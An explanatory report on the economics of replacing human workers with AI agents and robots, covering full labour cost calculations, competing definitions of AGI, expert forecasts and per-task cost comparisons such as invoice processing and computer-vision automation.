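# When AI Systems Could Replace Human Workers at Lower Cost: Thresholds for Knowledge Work and Physical Work

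## Tasks, jobs and the cost of labour

An AI system can replace a human worker at lower cost when it does the job as well as the worker and its total cost to the employer is lower. Economists have studied the same question for earlier machines, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

To close a small firm's accounts at the end of the month, a bookkeeper matches the bank statement to the ledger, finds two invoices that disagree, rings a supplier about one of them, posts the corrections and sends the owner a summary. Suppose the firm instead gives the same files to an AI agent, a program that works through many steps toward a goal with little human direction. The agent finishes before lunch, and the computing costs a few dollars. Has it replaced the bookkeeper?

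The figure of a few dollars leaves out a lot. Someone has to check the accounts, and if that takes the owner an afternoon, that time is part of the cost. An agent that gets eleven months out of twelve right may be worth less than that rate suggests, because nobody knows beforehand which month will be wrong. The bookkeeper also does other work during the month that the comparison didn't include. Some of the receipts are on paper in a drawer, where software can't reach them. "Can AI replace this person?" combines all of these questions, although a system can do well on one and badly on another.

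### How economists split a job into tasks

Economists usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. For the United States, the standard list is O\*NET, a Labor Department database with 19,281 tasks across nearly 900 occupations. A single task can involve several kinds of work. For tax preparers, preparing tax returns for individuals or small businesses includes gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) therefore used a language model to split every O\*NET task into three to six subtasks, 99,157 in total, and to estimate how much of the task's time each one takes.

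O\*NET entries can be divided further. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) build an economic model on what they call atomistic tasks, the small pieces of mental work that make up an entry. For an economist, the entry for teaching theories of economics includes recalling the theories, preparing slides, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets and reading students' facial expressions.

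Korinek and Suh break work down further than O\*NET entries do because they argue that nothing new appears at the atomistic level. At the O\*NET level, new technology keeps creating tasks, which suggests that people will always have something new to move into. Writing prompts for a chatbot is one such task, but it consists of deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. If that is right, being new does not protect a job from automation. This is a modelling assumption, though, and any list of tasks tends to leave out what connects them, such as remembering in June what the supplier agreed to in March.

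### Exposure, assistance and replacement

Much of the public argument about AI and jobs relies on exposure scores, which measure the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could technically perform or speed up, whatever the cost. Dominski and colleagues rate each subtask on three things: how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit expert judgement. Their score is the time-weighted average of these ratings, out of 100.

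The arithmetic is easier to see on the tax return. The subtasks below are theirs and the numbers are invented.

| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | AI could finish it alone | Person keeps an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 25% | 60% | no | no |
| Compute taxable income | 15% | 100% | yes | no |
| Enter the data | 20% | 100% | yes | no |
| Review the return | 15% | 40% | no | no |
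| Talk to the client | 20% | 20% | no | yes |
| Authorise submission | 5% | 0% | no | yes |

AI could save 60% of the time on this task and could finish 35% of it alone. People keep an advantage on 25% of it, leaving 75% where they do not. Averaging 60, 35 and 75 gives an exposure score of about 57. Yet no firm could hand the whole return to AI, and a person still has to sign it. Dominski and colleagues state that exposure measures capability and does not show whether AI displaces workers or complements them. They also note that one score can mean different things for two people with the same job title, since junior staff tend to work on a narrower set of tasks than senior staff.

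Assistance means that the machine takes over part of the work and the person keeps doing the rest. In proofreading, for example, software took over the routine checking, and proofreaders kept the part that demands more expertise (Thompson and Saccocio, 2026, *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*).

Replacement means that a machine does the work and no person does. The same article describes a hypothetical camera system that checks a bakery's ingredients for spoilage. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might well install one and stop paying people to check. A corner bakery would not, because the system costs about the same to build however much labour it saves. Only the factory replaces anyone, although the task is equally exposed in both places. Even the factory replaces people at only one task, and whoever checked the ingredients probably had other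 duties.

### What an employer pays for an hour of work

A machine has to cost less than the full cost of labour, which is wages plus benefits, payroll taxes, recruitment, training, management and workspace. This total is well above the wage. The worker's take-home pay doesn't affect the comparison, because the employer chooses between the person and the machine.

US government economists have a standard way of working this out, because they must put a price on the working time that regulations use up. The method in the EPA's *Handbook on Valuing Changes in Time Use Induced by Regulatory Requirements* (2020), from the Environmental Protection Agency, comes down to one line:

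full labour cost per hour = wage × (1 + benefit ratio) × (1 + overhead ratio)

The benefit ratio is the employer's spending on benefits divided by wages. Benefits include paid leave, bonuses, insurance, pensions and the employer's payroll taxes. The overhead ratio is spending on hiring, training, administration and office space divided by the total of wages and benefits. The handbook suggests using 20% for this ratio when analysts have no better figure.

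The wages come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which gives figures for May 2025. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks held 1.37 million jobs and earned a median of $24.36 an hour. The nearest category for the warehouse is people who move freight and stock by hand, who held 2.95 million jobs and earned a median of $19.35 an hour.

Benefit figures exist only for broader groups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) reports that in March 2026 private employers spent $25.00 on wages and $11.41 on benefits for office and administrative staff, a benefit-to-wage ratio of 0.456. For transportation and material moving workers, they spent $24.66 on wages and $11.15 on benefits, a ratio of 0.452.

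| Cost per hour worked | Bookkeeping clerk | Warehouse worker |
|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $24.36 | $19.35 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $11.12 | $8.75 |
| Overhead at 20% | $7.10 | $5.62 |
| Full labour cost | $42.58 | $33.72 |

The full cost is about 1.75 times the wage in both cases. A full-time year has 2,080 paid hours, but the benefit figures are per hour worked, so a yearly figure must leave out holidays and sick leave. Paid leave comes to about 11% of wages in office work, so the bookkeeper works around 1,870 hours and costs the employer roughly $80,000 a year, against pay of about $50,700. The same calculation for the warehouse worker gives roughly $65,000 against $40,200.

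Overhead is the least certain number in the table. The 20% default comes from five of the agency's past analyses, in which overhead ran from 11% to 34%. Wage data allow a rough check. US offices have about one first-line supervisor for every eleven other office and administrative workers, and the median supervisor earns $33.41 an hour. Adding benefits and dividing by eleven puts supervision alone at a little over $4 an hour per worker. This is somewhat too high, because supervisors also have other work, but it leaves less than $3 of the bookkeeper's $7.10 for recruitment, training, a desk and everything else, which looks low. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2025* (Kearsley, 2025) gives the US health department's higher default, which is to double the pre-tax wage. Doubling puts the bookkeeper at $48.72 and the warehouse worker at $38.70, so a fair range is $43 to $49 for the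 bookkeeper and $34 to $39 for the warehouse worker.

The warehouse figure in particular could shift with benefits and pay. Its benefit ratio comes from a group that also includes truck drivers and airline pilots. Benefits also vary with hours, equalling 46% of wages for full-time private-sector workers and 25% for part-time ones, according to the June edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026). Pay varies within the occupation too. The lowest-paid tenth of hand movers earn $15.03 an hour or less and the best-paid tenth $26.51 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*. At the same ratios, those wages imply full costs of $26 and $46 an hour, so a robot that is cheaper than the workers at one warehouse may be more expensive than those at another.

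Both wages are also slightly out of date. Private-sector wages rose 3.1% in the year to June 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Compensation costs for private industry workers up 3.3 percent*, 2026). Adjusting for that rise would add about a dollar to each total.

An employer saves the full cost of an hour's work only if it stops paying for that hour. If an AI agent takes over five hours of a bookkeeper's weekly work and the bookkeeper's salary stays the same, the firm has not saved any money yet, though it may put the freed time to good use.

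### Four scales of replacement

People make claims about replacement at four different scales, and it is often unclear which one they mean. The smallest is a single task, such as matching a bank statement to a ledger. The second is a whole job, such as everything a firm relies on its bookkeeper for, including phone calls and odd requests. The third is all knowledge work, meaning work that produces information and that a person can do at a computer. The largest is all work, which adds physical work, meaning work that requires moving, handling or operating things in the world.

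These differ greatly in scale. Bookkeeping clerks hold less than 1% of the 155 million US jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which leaves out the self-employed and most of farming. A system that replaced all of them would hardly affect the 13.7 million people in transportation and material moving, or the 6.4 million in construction and extraction.

Careful writers also switch between scales. Korinek and Suh define artificial general intelligence in their abstract as AI that can perform all tasks humans can, but in their introduction as AI that can perform all cognitive tasks. Under the second definition, bookkeeping could be fully automatable while the warehouse still hired people. Other definitions of general AI set different thresholds.

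### Agents, inference and robots

A language model costs a great deal to train once and a smaller amount each time someone uses it. Running the trained model is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. An AI agent runs a model in a loop. The model processes the task, calls a software tool such as a spreadsheet or a browser, processes the result and selects the next step. Each pass requires more inference, so closing a month's accounts costs far more than answering one question about them. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026.

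A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places built for people, and it can learn new ones through instructions or training, without a new body. A welding arm in a car factory, by contrast, repeats one motion extremely well inside a cage built around it. The owner of a general-purpose robot pays for its body up front, so the robot must do enough hours of useful work to recover that cost.

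An AI system has to meet four conditions to take over a job at a computer. It must be able to do the work to the standard the employer expects of the current worker, which is the capability threshold. Its cost, including human checking, must fall below the full labour cost, and the point where it does is the cost threshold. It must be reliable enough that fixing its failures doesn't cancel out the saving. And it must be able to do the whole job, including the parts that task lists leave out. Physical work adds two more conditions. The robot must be able to handle objects and move around in places that weren't set up for it, and its price, spread over the hours it actually works, must be below labour costs such as the warehouse worker's $34.

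## Definitions of general AI that compare it with human workers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental abilities, rather than in one skill such as chess. Researchers disagree about what would count. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford had said in 2023 that it was already here, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to describe their work as AGI, thinks that even today's models fall short, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text. Musser reports all three views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) and concludes that the term's meaning has shifted.

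These definitions are of little use to an employer. A model could be general in Agüera y Arcas's sense and still get the month's accounts wrong. Other definitions compare AI with human workers, which makes them more relevant to an employer. They differ on which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, whether it must be cheaper, whether physical work counts, and whether the machine must already be in use or only be possible.

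### Definitions that cover all work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to occupations, hours or wages, or whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. It also doesn't mention cost.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition covers physical work, such as warehouse jobs. In September 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, doubted that Astra met the definition. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported his doubts in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) and gave the definition as most economically valuable *cognitive* labour. With the added word "cognitive", a system that can't do physical work could qualify. OpenAI's more recent statement of purpose, Altman's *Our principles* (2026), keeps the goal of AGI that benefits all of humanity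 but does not define AGI.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future, uses much more precise wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defines full automation of labour as the point when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people.

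Both definitions come with instructions for respondents to ignore any part of the work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. "Unaided" is also a strict requirement. If the owner of the small firm has to spend an afternoon checking the agent's accounts, the agent isn't unaided, however little its computing costs.

An essay on wages from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, defines AGI as technology that can functionally substitute for human workers in all labour tasks. That includes physical tasks and any new tasks that appear in future, so workers could not avoid competing with it by moving into new kinds of jobs. The definition has no cost condition, so it would include a machine that could do everything at ten times a person's cost, even though hardly anyone would lose a job to it.

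### Definitions for computer work, and one for profit

Legg defines AGI on a scale with several levels. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, published by The Decoder, describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The DeepMind Institute, a forum for essays on AGI that Legg helps direct, uses a definition close to full AGI. Its launch essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Legg and the institute could therefore forecast "AGI" for dates that are years apart because they define it differently.

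The "drop-in remote worker" definition is closer to an ordinary hiring decision. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the phrase in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. It describes an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new employee, messages colleagues and uses the company's software. An agent meets this definition if it can fit into an existing job without the firm having to redesign the job.

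Anthropic included a similar threshold in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on when stronger models need stronger safeguards. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It was this narrow because the company wanted a warning that AI might speed up AI development.

The most exact definition comes from a survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It describes a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. For the bookkeeper, whose full labour cost is about $43 an hour, the limit is $213 an hour.

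One definition of AGI is based on profit rather than on tasks or workers. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to treat AGI as reached once OpenAI had systems capable of earning its early investors about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the two companies announced a different arrangement, in which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

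| Definition | Tasks that count | Human comparator | Is cost included? | Physical work? | Possible or in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | "Humans" | No | Unclear | Must exist |
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI | Every task | "Human workers" | Yes, must be cheaper | Yes | Possible |
| Grace and colleagues: full automation of labour | Every occupation | "Human workers" | Yes, must be cheaper | Yes | Possible |
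| Epoch AI | All tasks, including future ones | Workers in general | No | Yes | Must exist |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks most people do | Typical person | No | No | Must exist |
| Drop-in remote worker | A remote employee's job | A new remote hire | No | No | Must be ready to start work |
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold | One research job at Anthropic | Entry-level researcher | No | No | Must exist |
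| Microsoft and OpenAI's reported profit test | Anything that earns money | None | Only through profit | Irrelevant | Must be able to earn the profit |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional | Yes, up to five times human cost | No | Must be on sale |

An AI system could meet each of these definitions without any employer having replaced a worker with it. The definitions also don't compare the system with the cheapest person who would do the job to the required standard, which is the comparison that matters most to an employer. For example, a firm that can already send its bookkeeping to a cheaper contractor will compare the system with the contractor.

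### Four imagined systems

The differences are easier to see with examples. Suppose four systems exist, none of which can do physical work.

The $500 system does any computer work as well as the best professionals and costs $500 for each hour of human work it replaces. The $1 system attempts the same work for $1 an hour but fails one attempt in ten at any task. The theorem prover can prove famous theorems but cannot control a robot, and its other abilities are unspecified. The trainee matches the best professionals for $1 an hour, but only after six months of training with each new employer.

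| Definition | $500 system | $1 system | Theorem prover | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, if only computer work counts | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown | Yes |
| Grace and colleagues, both definitions | No | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI | No | No | No | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown | Yes |
| Drop-in remote worker | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic's 2025 threshold | Yes | Doubtful | Unknown | Yes |
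| Microsoft and OpenAI's reported profit test | Depends on earnings | Depends on earnings | Depends on earnings | Depends on earnings |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No | No | Unknown | Yes |

The system that costs $500 an hour is AGI under four of these definitions, but the small firm would never use it for its accounts. It saves money only on people whose full labour cost is above $500 an hour, which means a wage of about $285 an hour if benefits and overhead add the same proportion as they do for the bookkeeper. The Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit excludes this system because $500 is more than five times what most office workers cost per hour. The same limit would admit a system that costs $200 an hour, which is still far too expensive for bookkeeping, so a system can meet this definition without meeting the cost threshold.

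Saying that the $1 system works 90% of the time leaves out how its failures are distributed, which matters a great deal. If they were all in one tenth of the kinds of task, and the system beat top professionals at the rest, it would meet the institute's 90% requirement, and a manager could give the failing tenth to a person. If it instead failed one attempt in ten at every kind of task, a careful bookkeeper would outperform it at nearly every kind, and someone would have to check all its work.

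The theorem prover is the hardest to classify. It has no body, so it fails any definition that includes physical work. For the other definitions, knowing only that it can prove theorems tells us very little about whether it qualifies. Most people can't prove famous theorems, so the ability isn't relevant to minimal AGI. Such systems now exist. The podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that an OpenAI model recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. That is strong evidence that AI can solve very difficult problems, but much weaker evidence that it could call a supplier and sort out an invoice.

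The trainee does not qualify as a drop-in worker, but it could still save a firm money, whether or not it counts as AGI. If the six months of training take up half the time of one employee who costs $80,000 a year, the firm spends $20,000 on training. A firm that then stops paying for a full-time bookkeeper recovers the money in about three months, while a firm that needs only five hours of bookkeeping a week would take almost two years.

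### What forecasters have predicted

Because these definitions differ so much, forecasts of "AGI" would differ even if everyone agreed about the technology. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) illustrates this with a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences about several thresholds. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that within 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid for. For 99% of tasks, the median was 50 years.

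The AI Impacts surveys show a larger gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour, and its cause is less clear. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers gave full automation of labour a 50% chance within 122 years, or by about 2138, and HLMI the same chance by 2061. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, Grace and colleagues found that the dates had moved to 2116 for full automation and 2047 for HLMI, still 69 years apart.

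Yet the two definitions are nearly the same. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they couldn't do. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have considered adoption despite being told not to. The occupation question also came after several questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may make people more cautious.

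Small changes in wording also had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Researchers asked for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. A single headline date from these surveys therefore deserves little trust, even when HLMI is precisely defined.

The researchers also misjudged which tasks AI would master last. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and 17 years to install the wiring in a new house. AI solved the mathematical problem in three years. When the survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, the most common group of answers was computer and mathematical work. These errors matter for any definition that requires AI to do *every*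 task, because the date when AI meets such a definition depends on the hardest remaining task.

The newest large survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It asked when a majority of the panel would agree that AGI, by the institute's definition, exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, gave the same chance and a date of 2047. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecasts imply even odds by roughly 2057.

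Those dates may already be too late. The median forecast from the same panel's experts was that, by the end of 2026, AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results, which changed some people's minds.

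Other forecasters expect human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) much sooner, with a median of 2030 in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. There, HLMI means AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task. Unlike the AI Impacts definition, it doesn't include cost or physical work. The two groups were forecasting different events at different times, so the 17-year gap between 2030 and the AI Impacts survey's 2047 is not a disagreement about one event. The forecasting company FutureSearch had the same problem when it compared how individual forecasters had changed their views. It used a shared definition, that machines can do most purely cognitive labour with better quality, speed and cost than humans, but acknowledges that this is a stretch for some of the people included.

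The best-known forecasts of late 2026 also use different thresholds:

- **Shane Legg** said in September that it was too early to declare AGI and kept to a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, as 凤凰网科技 reported. The comparator is a typical person, and only cognitive tasks count.
- **Demis Hassabis**, also a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and proposes an "Einstein Test": could a system that knew only the physics of 1911 work out general relativity? Very few employees could.
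- **Dwarkesh Patel** expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Patel's argument is that AI will soon match the best AI researchers and then speed up its own improvement.
- **Ege Erdil**, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that such a speed-up produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, whose introduction leaves "full automation" undefined.

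Legg's forecast of 2028 and Erdil's of 2040 are compatible, because AI could handle ordinary cognitive tasks in 2028 and take another twelve years to automate everything else, particularly if that includes physical work such as plumbing. Some disagreement would remain even if forecasters shared the same definitions. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated Erdil, puts the chance of the same event by the same date at more than 50%, while Erdil puts it at 20%. They disagree about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without much more computing power or data.

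All four forecasts are about AI's ability and none includes a price, so none is a forecast of when a firm would save money by replacing its bookkeeper with AI.

### Replacing workers without general AI

RethinkX, a think tank that studies how new technologies displace old ones, argues in *Myth* (2026) that machines can displace labour on a large scale without general AI. A robot that folds laundry or stocks shelves only needs to be good at that task, and a collection of narrow systems could cover a great deal of work. AlphaFold, for example, can only predict the structures of proteins, but it does so at close to experimental accuracy. Where a robot's software isn't good enough yet, RethinkX expects a person to operate the robot remotely while the software learns from the data.

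AI can replace workers before AGI exists. The bread factory with the spoilage camera can stop paying people to check ingredients whether or not the camera understands bread. But RethinkX also expects that by the 2040s machines will be able to do virtually everything people can do, better and more cheaply. That is very nearly the AI Impacts definition of HLMI, which refers to "machines" in the plural and doesn't require a single general system. So the dispute is less about whether AGI has to come first than about how much it would cost to do all the work with separate narrow systems.

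Building a separate system for each task could cost a lot, and a small employer like the corner bakery may never recover the expense. A general system spreads its development cost over every task it can do. Operating robots remotely also adds labour costs. If each robot needs its own operator, an hour of robot work still uses an hour of paid human work, so the employer saves only if the operator costs much less than the warehouse worker. If one operator runs four robots at the warehouse worker's rate of $34 an hour, each robot still costs $8.50 an hour in labour, before the cost of the machine.

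Much broader systems also have gaps. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel argues that a model like GPT-6 cannot yet automate all white-collar work because current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their productivity. Patel is not sceptical about AI progress in general, and eleven days earlier had forecast superintelligence by 2030.

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, found similar gaps in Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and notes that this excludes most actual jobs. Even by this standard, Mollick judged Fable only "almost" AGI. Fable built a website recreating a famously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick thinks the work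 would have taken people months and found no major errors in it, but judged the first version joyless and the second childish. Fable could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but did not detect any of them on its own.

Mollick also told Fable to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and need no more than 20 minutes of attention a month. Fable screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 city and county governments, and designed a newsletter to tell equipment sales reps about upcoming parks and water projects. Mollick stopped the experiment before launch, but suspected that the business would need a few hours of human work a week. If it needed three hours a week, the extra work would cost about $6,600 a year at the bookkeeper's full labour cost, a third of the $20,000 target.

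## When AI costs less than a worker at the same task

To find out whether a machine is cheaper than a person at a task, an employer has to add up the full cost of getting the task done, including the kind of human help Mollick's newsletter business would have needed.

### The cost of one task

For a single task, the sum looks like this:

machine cost per task = (set-up cost ÷ number of tasks) + inference cost + integration and upkeep + review cost

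Set-up cost is what the firm spends before the first useful result, which includes choosing a system, connecting it to the accounting software, writing its instructions and trying it on old records. The firm pays this once, so the cost per task depends on how many tasks the system does before the firm replaces it. Integration and upkeep covers keeping the system running when a supplier changes its invoices or a software vendor changes its product. Firms mostly pay for this by the year, so the cost per task also falls as the number of tasks per year grows. Review cost is the time a person spends checking the result, multiplied by that person's full labour cost.

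The cost of having a worker do a task is the full labour cost per hour multiplied by the hours the task takes. AI reaches the cost threshold when it costs the same as the worker for that task. The formula assumes that every AI result passes review, and failures would add to the AI's cost.

In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) build a theoretical model with a similar structure but add a risk penalty to both sides. The penalty covers errors, absence and turnover for people, and reliability, compliance and reputation for AI. In the simplest version, the whole task goes to whichever costs less, so if the two costs are already close, a small fall in the price of AI can move all of a firm's work on that task from people to AI at once.

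Inference is the easiest cost to look up because providers publish their prices. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% below the price of its predecessor (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). That was also 20% below the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*). Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2 (price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cost half as much as GPT-6 Astra (Popular AI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol*).

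| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | $4 | $0.40 | $20 |

Input is the text a model receives, and output is the text it generates. Cached input is text the provider has stored from an earlier step, and it costs much less to process again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's cache price.

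Two models with the same token prices can cost different amounts to use, because one may need far more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compared the two models when both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. At their lowest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $2.37. The models earned the same intelligence score at their best settings, but they may not be equally good at their lowest.

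### The same task at two firms

Suppose a bookkeeper takes ten minutes to check a supplier's invoice against the order and post it. At $42.58 an hour, that costs $7.10. An agent does the same job in ten steps. Each step adds 2,000 tokens of new input, and the agent generates 5,000 tokens of output in total. At Fable 5.2's prices, the new input costs $0.16, rereading earlier steps costs about $0.02 and the output costs $0.20, for a total of $0.38. The bookkeeper then spends two minutes checking the result, which costs $1.42.

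Set-up costs $20,000, which the firm spreads over three years, and upkeep costs $4,000 a year. The labour cost and token prices here are real, and the other numbers are invented.

| Cost per invoice | 1,000 invoices a year | 50,000 invoices a year |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | $6.67 | $0.13 |
| Integration and upkeep | $4.00 | $0.08 |
| Inference | $0.38 | $0.38 |
| Review | $1.42 | $1.42 |
| Machine total | $12.47 | $2.01 |
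| Bookkeeper | $7.10 | $7.10 |

The large firm could save about $254,000 a year, while the small one would lose about $5,400, even though both use the same agent and it does the job equally well. Each invoice saves $5.30 before set-up and upkeep. The yearly share of these fixed costs is $10,667, so a firm needs to process about 2,000 invoices a year to break even.

The small firm would also find it hard to turn the time saved into lower payroll, because the agent frees only 133 hours a year, or 7% of a full-time bookkeeper's hours. At the large firm, it frees about 6,700 hours, the equivalent of three and a half full-time bookkeepers.

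Review makes up about 70% of the AI's cost at the large firm. Halving the price of tokens would save the firm $0.19 per invoice, and halving review time would save $0.71. For short office tasks like this one, the price of the model may not matter much.

### What MIT FutureTech found about computer vision

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, a study from the MIT FutureTech research group, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of comparison across the whole US economy to computer vision, which is software that classifies or measures what is in an image. They asked which visual tasks a firm could automate for less than it would cost to keep paying people to do them.

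The researchers started from the O\*NET database and split its tasks by type of activity. They filtered these down to 1,922 candidates, which they reviewed by hand. Checking that trays hold the required items counted as a vision task, while operating an ultrasound machine did not. Thompson, one of the study's authors, wrote in November 2026 that it covered about 1,000 vision tasks in roughly 800 occupations. The 2024 paper counts 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming, but the main result is the same in both accounts.

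The researchers then surveyed people who knew the jobs, getting an average of nine answers per task. They asked how accurate a worker has to be and how much it would cost to collect more training examples. Accuracy matters because the amount of data a system needs rises very steeply as the permitted error rate falls.

Besides data and computing, they included engineering costs of $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. They assumed that a system lasts five years and needs retraining every year. For labor costs, they took the wages of everyone in the firm who does the task, multiplied them by about 1.45 to include benefits, and counted only the share of working time spent on the task. They considered a task worth automating if the system cost less than this labor over five years.

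Only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth automating by this test. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of all pay in these businesses, so the tasks worth automating accounted for about 0.4%. Thirty-six percent of jobs included at least one vision task, and 8% included at least one worth automating.

In the paper's bakery example, bakers spend roughly 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. For a bakery with five bakers earning $48,000 each, that checking costs about $14,000 a year, far less than building and running a vision system would. By the paper's formula, engineering alone would cost about $2.9 million over five years in present value, and a bakery would need roughly 150 bakers for the saved time to be worth that much.

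A company with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Even for a firm the size of Walmart, automating about 15% of its vision tasks would not be worthwhile.

The engineering cost is a weak point. The study uses one figure for every task, taken from a single case study of a project that predicted time series and did not involve images. Vision tasks vary a lot. A follow-up paper from the group, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), rates one task as 20 separate judgements with two possible answers each, and another as a single judgement among 500 animal species.

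Still, the result holds up fairly well when the assumptions change. Cutting engineering costs to a fifth raises the share of vision wages worth automating from 23% to at most 33%. Svanberg and colleagues also tried a "bare-bones" case in which data and computing are free and a small team builds the system for $165,000. Even then, only 49% of vision wages were worth automating. Scale had the largest effect. If one system could do a given task for every employer in the country, 88% of those wages would be worth automating.

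The 23% estimate is out of date. It is based on 2022 wages, 2023 computing prices, and the assumption that each firm pays to adapt a system to each task. In one of the study's projections, where system costs halve every year, the share reaches 50% by 2026.

### Renting a general model by the token

Firms that rent a general model share the cost of developing it, an arrangement close to the nationwide system in the MIT calculation. Thompson argues that scale is therefore less of a barrier, because a firm can start renting such a model for much less than it would cost to have its own vision system built.

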